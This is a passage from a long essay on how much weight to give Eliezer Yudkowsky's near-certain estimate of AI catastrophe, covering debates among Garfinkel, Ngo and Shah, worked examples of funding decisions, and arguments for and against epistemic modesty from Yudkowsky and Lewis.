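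Gwern and Ngo both stressed that opinion in the field has moved a long way towards Yudkowsky, and Ngo found this more compelling than anything on Garfinkel's list. Garfinkel's counterexample was someone who forecasts a 50% chance of nuclear war. People who had ignored the danger might later move towards that forecast without reaching it, but this wouldn't show that 50% was right.

The shift in opinion is good evidence that Yudkowsky was a better guide than most of the field fifteen years ago, but weak evidence for near-certainty now. Suppose that researchers who once put the risk at 0.1% now put it at 10%. Their odds have risen from 1:999 to 1:9, a factor of 111. Another factor of 9 would bring them to even odds, which is roughly what Yudkowsky remembers believing in the early 2010s. On these figures, he was much closer than they were to the view they now hold. But he has since become more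 pessimistic, and to go from 10% to 99% their odds would have to rise by a factor of 891.

### Whether the weight changes any decision

Ngo also argued that the exact weight matters less than people think, because the main benefit of deferring is learning which ideas to take seriously. Shah thought this was true for researchers but not for people who have to act now. A funder deciding whether to move nearly all its biosecurity money to AI needs a probability.

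Ngo replied that if Yudkowsky's credences were twice as high as they should be, this would seldom change a grant decision, because everything else is so uncertain. Another commenter disagreed, because many important grants reduce one grave danger but increase another. In nuclear policy, critics of every strategy can argue that it makes war more likely or worse, so a factor of two may determine whether a project does good or harm. Ngo answered that, at least in alignment, a project is not worth pursuing unless its expected benefits are at least double its expected harms.

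Shah thought the differences were far larger than twofold. If AI is going to kill everyone anyway, preventing extinction by pandemic achieves nothing in the long run, so the value of the biosecurity work must be multiplied by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the p(doom) from AI. This divides the value by 10,000 at 99.99%, the figure Shah attributed to Yudkowsky, and by less than 2 at Shah's own estimate of below 50%. When someone suggested that Yudkowsky's figure was nearer 95%, Shah said that his examples would still produce very large, though smaller, differences. At 95%, the value of the biosecurity work is divided by 20.

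These divisors apply in full only to someone who adopts Yudkowsky's estimate outright. The last column below shows the result for a funder who gives that estimate 30% of the weight and the rest to people who put p(doom) at 50%.

| Yudkowsky's p(doom) | Divisor if the funder adopts it | Divisor if it gets 30% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.7 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 2.9 |

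With partial deference, it hardly matters whether Yudkowsky puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 95% or 99.99%. Even if he thought biosecurity worthless, someone who gave his view 30% of the weight would lower their estimate of its value by at most 30%. The calculation also leaves out the people biosecurity would save in the years before an AI catastrophe.

Averaging does much less to limit the influence of a claim that something is enormously valuable. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky believed he could cut the risk by perhaps 10 percentage points if he had more energy and better project management, while the rest of the field could cut it by no more than 0.01. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much. If he had, giving his view 30% of the weight would imply that he could cut the risk by at least 3 points, even if everyone else expected no reduction. An organisation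 devoted to improving his health, another of Shah's examples, would then look like one of the best projects in the world.

Ngo worked through the health example differently. He assumed that the organisation's value depends mainly on whether a few claims behind Yudkowsky's research are true, and supposed that Yudkowsky thinks this 90% likely while Ngo and every other researcher think it 10% likely. A funder who treats Yudkowsky as no better than a typical researcher uses roughly 0.1. A funder who halves his confidence and then gives him 30% of the weight gets

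0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205,

which is only about twice as much. Without the halving it would be 0.34. Ngo granted that doubling or halving Yudkowsky's weight could matter a good deal to people who defer heavily. His point was that it matters less whether they defer to a Yudkowsky who is 90% confident or to one who is 45% confident.

Shah called Ngo's method a "crazy way" to estimate cost-effectiveness. Suppose one person thinks there is a 70% chance that the advocates of deworming children are right, and another thinks there is a 50% chance. By Ngo's method, they differ by a factor of 1.4 about deworming. But the method leaves out how much good deworming does if the advocates are right, which could be many times what the same money achieves elsewhere.

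Ngo's arithmetic is correct when everyone agrees on how valuable a project would be if the claims behind it were true. Most of Shah's examples involve disagreements over that value, and in those cases the weight given to Yudkowsky's judgment can matter enormously.

### Combining plans instead of probabilities

Ngo later said that he didn't want people to average probabilities at all. A commenter on *ingroup deference*, an essay about when effective altruists should trust one another's judgment, gave an example of how averaging can go wrong. Suppose you believe your plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts believe it has a 10% chance of earning $100. If you average the chances (50%) and the payoffs ($550) separately, you get a value of $275. But the plan is worth $900 by your estimate and $10 by the experts', and the average of those is $455. The first method goes wrong because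 it ignores that the person who expects the higher chance of success also expects the higher payoff.

The essay's author replied that ordinary probability can handle this. If you give each account a 50% chance of being right, the expected value is 0.5 × 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.5 × 0.1 × $100, which is again $455. The example is a reason not to average each number separately, but it doesn't show that all-things-considered views are useless for making decisions.

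Ngo instead proposed working out what each worldview recommends doing, then looking for a compromise between the plans. He pictured a parliament in which each worldview has votes in proportion to its weight. Voting on every question separately might produce contradictory decisions, so the worldviews would have to bargain. Each would give way on some questions to get its way on those it cared about most. Yudkowsky's worldview, for example, would get a share of the time spent training promising researchers but wouldn't take over the biosecurity budget. Ngo admitted that nobody knows how to run such negotiations in general.

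Ngo thought the weight given to a person's judgment should ideally depend on how well their past advice would have worked. He considered accurate predictions only a rough substitute, because someone could predict AI progress brilliantly and have no idea what to do about it. He found Yudkowsky's advice easy to assess because its main effect was that people began working on alignment earlier. Shah thought this effect was probably good but harder to judge. Several machine learning researchers had dismissed the subject to Shah as "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky", others might have started the field without Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky's forceful rhetoric may have drawn people to the wrong problems.

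Shah accepted the parliament as a reasonable model but denied that it makes the weights unimportant. Money and time are limited, so giving more to one worldview leaves less for the others. If Yudkowsky's share falls from 50% to 30%, a fifth of all the resources goes elsewhere. Ngo answered that more money would change little in alignment because people didn't know how to use it at the time. Shah pointed to other limited resources, such as newcomers. If organisers send 20% of them to study Yudkowsky's approach instead of 10%, twice as many people may end up working on it.

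Political influence was another of Shah's examples, and it has become a bigger problem for Ngo's proposal since 2022. Bargaining between worldviews works best when their supporters care about different things, but MIRI now asks governments to halt frontier AI development, while many others worried about AI want developers to continue with better safeguards. A donor can divide money between the two campaigns, but a government can't carry out a fraction of a worldwide halt.

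Another critic thought Ngo's approach meant giving up too early on understanding the disagreement. Yudkowsky and his opponents each rely on general principles that have worked in many other cases, and at least one of these principles must fail for alignment. The critic wanted people to investigate where each principle holds and admit their uncertainty until they know. Ngo agreed that this is better when people have time for it, but saw deference as an approach for people who lack the time and still have to choose.

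### Who ends up in the pool of experts

If Yudkowsky gets no special weight, the obvious substitute is the average opinion of people who have studied AI risk. Garfinkel considered this better but still far from ideal, partly because the field attracts people who are already inclined to worry. Selection can also affect which arguments people discover and spread. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, gave this as one reason to distrust estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. If many people are paid to look for reasons to worry and few to look for reasons not to, the known arguments will lean towards worry even if everyone assesses them honestly.

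One commenter replied to Sempere that this imbalance matters less as a field gets older. Ten times as much effort on one side greatly affects who finds the tenth argument, but has much less effect on who finds the thousandth. By then, readers can examine the main considerations for themselves. The commenter also thought that outsiders are biased, because a machine uprising sounds like science fiction and is hard to take seriously. Outsiders' lower estimates are therefore not a neutral standard for correcting insiders' higher ones.

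The people in the pool have also influenced one another. A commenter on Garfinkel's post offered Nate Soares as further support for Yudkowsky's view, since Soares came to the field much later and reached nearly the same p(doom) for similar reasons. Another commenter replied that MIRI was unlikely to have put someone who disagreed in charge. Soares's agreement is some evidence, because he could have examined the arguments and rejected them, but it is weaker evidence than agreement from someone who reached the same conclusion without Yudkowsky's influence.

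*Ingroup deference* suggests weighing a group's unusual belief by how its members came to hold it. If they started with ordinary opinions and changed them after doing research, an observer who knows this should move towards their view. If they held the belief from the beginning, the observer should move back towards what everyone else thinks. By this test, Yudkowsky's confidence that machines will soon surpass people earns little extra weight, because he has expected it since the start of his career. But he began by wanting superhuman AI as quickly as possible and came to fear it only after years of work on how to build it, which is a reason to take his belief in the danger more seriously.

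## Yudkowsky's case against epistemic modesty and the replies

In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky argues against *epistemic modesty*, the view that people should give their own reasoning little special weight against that of others who are equally or better informed. He calls this view "modest epistemology" and thinks it stops capable people from noticing mistakes and trying to fix them.

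### When to expect to beat received opinion

Yudkowsky starts with the stock market, where he accepts the case for modesty. He says neither he nor his readers can predict a 5% move in Microsoft's share price over the next two months. Thousands of skilled traders are looking for mispriced shares, and any of them can profit from an error by trading on it, which also corrects the price. He adapts an old joke about an economist who won't pick up a $20 bill in the street because somebody would already have taken a real one. Yudkowsky says you should pick up a bill you see on a quiet street, but doubt your eyes if you think one has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station.

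Yudkowsky believed that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, costing the country trillions of dollars. The bank's governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and nobody else controlled the money supply. Investors who saw the mistake couldn't profit from it, because share prices already reflected the bad policy. A serious error by eminent economists could therefore last for years, and an outsider might well notice it.

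Soon after Yudkowsky made this criticism, the Bank of Japan got a new governor and, under pressure from the prime minister, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that the economy had been shrinking and then grew by 2.3%, and concludes that it had been short of money. One reader doubted that the earlier policy was so bad. Between 1992 and 2007, output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year in Japan, against 2.0% in the United States, and Japanese unemployment never went above 5.6%. Neither these figures nor a single burst of growth shows whether the new policy worked.

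Yudkowsky's judgment in this example was also less independent than it seems. He took his criticism from economics bloggers such as Scott Sumner, and he later found that Nobel laureates had said similar things. He was choosing between experts, which is easier than seeing something they have all missed.

He had less outside support when he treated his wife's severe winter depression. A small lightbox had not helped her but sunlight in Chile had, so he spent about $600 on 130 bright bulbs, although he could find no study of this approach. Her symptoms mostly went away in the first winter and partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. One patient is weak evidence for a treatment, but the experiment was cheap and he could see the result.

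Yudkowsky raises the same question about his own field. Hardly any academics worked on AI alignment before 2015, and he asks whether he should have inferred that there was no useful work to do. By his reasoning he shouldn't have, because academics had little to gain from working on it. This is a good defence of his decision to start working on alignment, but not of his present estimate of the risk from AI.

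### Aumann's theorem

The best-known mathematical argument for modesty comes from a theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976. It concerns two people who have the same *priors*, the probabilities they would give before seeing any evidence, and who always update correctly on what they learn. Their current probabilities for some claim are also *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Aumann showed that the two probabilities must then be equal. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson later extended the result, showing that even under weaker assumptions, people with the same priors who continue to disagree must be making some error.

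Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to conclude that people who disagree should move towards each other, because this confuses the result of good reasoning with a method for achieving it. Ideal reasoners agree because each makes the best possible use of the evidence, including the other's opinion, and neither gives up their own best estimate for the sake of agreement. Similarly, he argues, someone who knew everything would give almost every claim a probability near 0 or 1, but the rest of us wouldn't learn anything by making our beliefs more extreme.

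Even ideal reasoners need not settle on the average of their estimates. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) gives an example from the software developer Hal Finney. Someone tosses two coins out of sight, and both land heads. You learn only the first result and your friend learns only the second, so each of you says there is a 50% chance that both are heads. But if your friend had seen tails, they would have said 0%. You can therefore infer that the second coin is heads, your friend can infer the same about the first, and you both move to 100%, whereas averaging your estimates would have left you at 50%.

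The theorem's conditions rarely hold outside mathematics. *Epistemic modesty* (2017), a blog post prompted by Yudkowsky's book, takes as its basic case someone who shares your priors and is exactly as intelligent, rational and well informed as you. People who disagree about AI risk often start from different assumptions about how technology develops, and the theorem doesn't establish what they should do. Even where it shows that somebody has made a mistake, it doesn't identify the person who made it.

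### Yudkowsky's other objections

Yudkowsky thinks people should take one another's judgment into account, but he recommends spending more time on the subject itself than on how reliable you and others are, while keeping track of who turns out to be right. For example, he once spent a couple of months writing a lesson on *sunk costs* (money or effort already spent, which can make people reluctant to quit), although his colleague Anna Salamon had told him to find some volunteers and improvise. The lesson failed, and since then he has been slow to disagree with her once she has heard his reasons. He adds that outsiders would have trusted him over her at the time, because he had the more impressive record as a teacher. A reader objected that neither was an expert in teaching, and that a modest person would have asked someone who was.

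Yudkowsky's main objection is that modesty ignores relevant information. As he understands it, a modest person who has studied common errors of judgment and practised avoiding them should count only the fact that they *think* they reason well. Since many cranks think so too, the modest person should assume they are no more reliable than the average person who thinks they reason well. He applies the same rule to dreaming. If a third of the moments in which people believe they are awake occur in dreams, the rule implies that you should now think there is a 33% chance that you are asleep. He considers this absurd because you have much better evidence that you are awake, even if a dreamer would claim to have it too.

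He also asks why modest people don't believe in God, as most of humanity does. When he put this to someone who favoured modesty, that person answered, "Just no." Yudkowsky replied that anyone who answers this way is using their own judgment about when to defer, so they can't forbid others to do the same. He isn't worried that cranks will abuse this freedom, because they can abuse any stated rule of reasoning.

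Yudkowsky also offers a psychological explanation of why modesty appeals to people. He says some are so afraid of failing in public that they won't attempt anything uncertain, even when they would lose little by trying. In his view, many also feel that a person needs a certain standing to aim at something important, and they resent anyone who aims higher than their standing allows. He thinks they often express this resentment as a warning about overconfidence. As evidence, he says that people who try to do much better than usual get accused of overconfidence, while hardly anyone gets accused of underconfidence for attempting too little.

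One commenter had the opposite impression, finding that modesty took "a monastic discipline" that almost nobody has, because confident people get hired and followed. Each account may be true of some people. Yudkowsky accepts that a belief can be correct even if people hold it for bad reasons, so the psychology of modesty adds little to his case against it.

### Lewis's defence of modesty

Lewis defends a much stronger kind of modesty than most people practise. He thinks your credence should nearly always depend on what your *epistemic peers* (people as likely as you to be right) and superiors believe, with your own opinion counting for no more than any other peer's.

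Lewis imagines two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After they have shared all their reasons, Adam still thinks it 80% likely and Beatrice 40%. An outsider who knows nothing about trees, but knows that the two are equally reliable, should say 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say the same, because neither has any more reason than the outsider to favour Adam's judgment or Beatrice's.

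The benefit shows up over many trees. Suppose they face a long series of such cases and 60% of the trees turn out to be oaks. A common way to score a forecast is to count an oak as 1 and any other tree as 0, then square the difference between the forecast and the result, so lower scores are better. The average scores are

- Adam: 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28
- Beatrice: 0.6 × 0.6² + 0.4 × 0.4² = 0.28
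- the midpoint: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

If 80% of the trees were oaks, Adam's estimate would be more accurate than the midpoint. But if he and Beatrice are peers, he has no reason to expect his estimate to be more accurate than hers.

This argument is hard to fault when people know who their peers are, but in practice they have to find out. *How modest should you be* claims that arguments about the subject itself should sometimes help decide who counts as a peer or superior. Lewis accepts that nobody can start without some judgments of their own. His example is someone in the early 1940s who wants to know whether a vastly more powerful bomb is possible. Explosives experts would probably have said no, and the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. To know whom to ask, you would already need to know something about the bomb. AI risk raises the same problem, since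 machine learning researchers, alignment researchers and professional forecasters all have some claim to be the experts.

Lewis's version of modesty mostly escapes the objection about God. He gives theism a credence of about 10%, well below what a poll of humanity would suggest, because most believers didn't reach their belief independently and because better-informed people tend to be atheists. This requires judgment about whose opinion counts, as Yudkowsky says it must, but Lewis uses that judgment to weigh other people's opinions rather than to trust his own opinion about God.

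Philosophers who study disagreement are divided over modesty. Lewis's view is a form of *conciliationism*, which says that peers who disagree should move towards each other's views, and he admits that only a minority of these philosophers hold such views. Opponents think a person may stand firm. Modesty therefore seems to defeat itself, because a modest person should defer to the majority of experts who reject it. Lewis responds that many theories run into trouble when applied to themselves, and he makes an exception for beliefs about modesty. A reader of Yudkowsky's book thought this exception perfectly consistent, because modest people can hold that they should defer on certain kinds of question and that whether to be modest isn't one of them. The reader concluded that Yudkowsky's general argument doesn't apply to most real people, and that his specific cases, such as the Bank of Japan,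 are more persuasive.

Research on forecasting partly supports both sides. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has found *superforecasters*, people who predict world events better than professional analysts year after year. So some people can reasonably believe that their judgment is better than average, as Yudkowsky says. But careful averages of many forecasts beat almost every individual, and the superforecasters have proved their skill on scored questions.

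### Saying one thing and acting on another

If everyone were modest, people could count the same opinion twice. Suppose Beatrice hears Adam's estimate of 80%, moves from 40% to 60% and tells people only the new number. Charlie, who also thinks 40%, averages his own view with Adam's 80% and Beatrice's 60%, and gets 60%, but the three original opinions average about 53%. Charlie's answer is too high because Adam's opinion has reached him both directly and through Beatrice.

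Lewis recommends keeping two credences. You tell others your inside view, which he calls your credence by your own lights, and you act on your all-things-considered view. This also answers the worry that modest people would never discover anything, because a researcher can develop an unpopular theory and argue hard for it while admitting that the majority is probably right. Lewis quotes Scott Sumner, the economist Yudkowsky trusted about Japan, as an example. Sumner argues for his own theory but thinks that anyone who became dictator should adopt the policy most economists support.

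The distinction matters for anyone using Yudkowsky's p(doom). If his near-certainty is an inside view, other people can reasonably average it with theirs, and he could hold a lower all-things-considered view without contradiction. The distinction also helps with Ngo's worry that Garfinkel's method favours people who say little. Ngo ended that argument, in the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, with "Modesty epistemology delenda est", echoing a Roman senator's repeated demand that Carthage be destroyed. Few people publish both their inside view and their all-things-considered view, but if they did, critics could judge their original thinking and their final judgment separately.

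### What follows for Yudkowsky's own estimates

If Yudkowsky is right about modesty, someone who has studied AI risk may trust their own conclusion over the field's, as he does, and may also trust it over his. A researcher who has read his arguments carefully and still puts p(doom) at 5% is doing what he recommends, so his case against modesty is not a reason to adopt his estimate.

Yudkowsky believed the bloggers who criticised the Bank of Japan because he had seen them make correct predictions and their reasoning made sense to him. This suggests a test for choosing whom to believe. Applying it to Yudkowsky means examining his past predictions and his arguments, as Garfinkel asked readers to do.

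Lewis suggests a different test for people who think they have a powerful argument the experts have missed. They should publish it and see how far the experts move. By this test, the field's move towards Yudkowsky suggests that his arguments were important, but they look weaker than he believes because few researchers have become nearly certain of doom. Yudkowsky could answer that other researchers still haven't understood his arguments. Lewis distrusts that kind of answer because cranks rely on it too, but it is sometimes true.

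Lewis also thought that effective altruists and LessWrong readers were too quick to dismiss outside experts, and then agreed with a few "thought leaders" of their own to the point of "fawning obeisance". He thought modesty would correct this by making people notice how small the gap is between their favourite thinkers and other experts. So a reader who accepts Lewis's argument has no reason to defer to Yudkowsky over other experts.

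In the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Yudkowsky's colleague Bensinger complained that effective altruists are too timid and start too many projects because their leaders suggest them, when they should act on their own models of the world. Someone can agree with this and still give Yudkowsky a large share of whatever deference remains. For example, a person who gives other people's views 80% of the weight, and Yudkowsky a tenth of that, gives him 8%. If they cut the total to 40% but give him a quarter of it, his weight rises to 10%.

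One alignment researcher considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the danger of extinction from AI, but believes that excessive deference to him led people to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading others not to build dangerous AI. In 2016, the researcher would have given a technical justification for studying decision theory, but they now wish they had said they were studying it mainly because Yudkowsky was. People could then have questioned Yudkowsky's reasons directly, instead of assuming that everyone had reached the same conclusion independently.

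A reader of Lewis's essay simulated a similar problem in which people guessed a cow's weight one after another, each combining their own rough observation with the average so far. Individual guesses were most accurate when everyone gave the average about 78% of the weight. With more weight than that on the average, so little new information came in that individuals usually did worse too. With less, any one person could do better by copying the average, but would then add no information for those who came later. The exact figure depends on the set-up, but being right yourself does conflict with helping others to be right.

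Garfinkel defends deference by newcomers to AI risk, who have little information of their own to add. If he had ten hours to form a view about some use of nanotechnology, he says, he wouldn't spend them learning the chemistry and engineering, and he certainly wouldn't ignore people who had already studied the question. Yudkowsky's advice to build your own model is good for someone with years to spend, but it doesn't help a student who has to choose a career this spring.

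Duncan Sabien, who co-wrote the 2026 anniversary statement with Yudkowsky, has advised that "if you are going to defer, defer reasonably." He was objecting to readers who dismiss Yudkowsky because some experts do, since one can find someone with credentials to say almost anything. For the same reason, newcomers shouldn't accept near-certain doom because one well-known thinker believes it. They can ask several people who disagree with one another and find out which of them reached their views independently.
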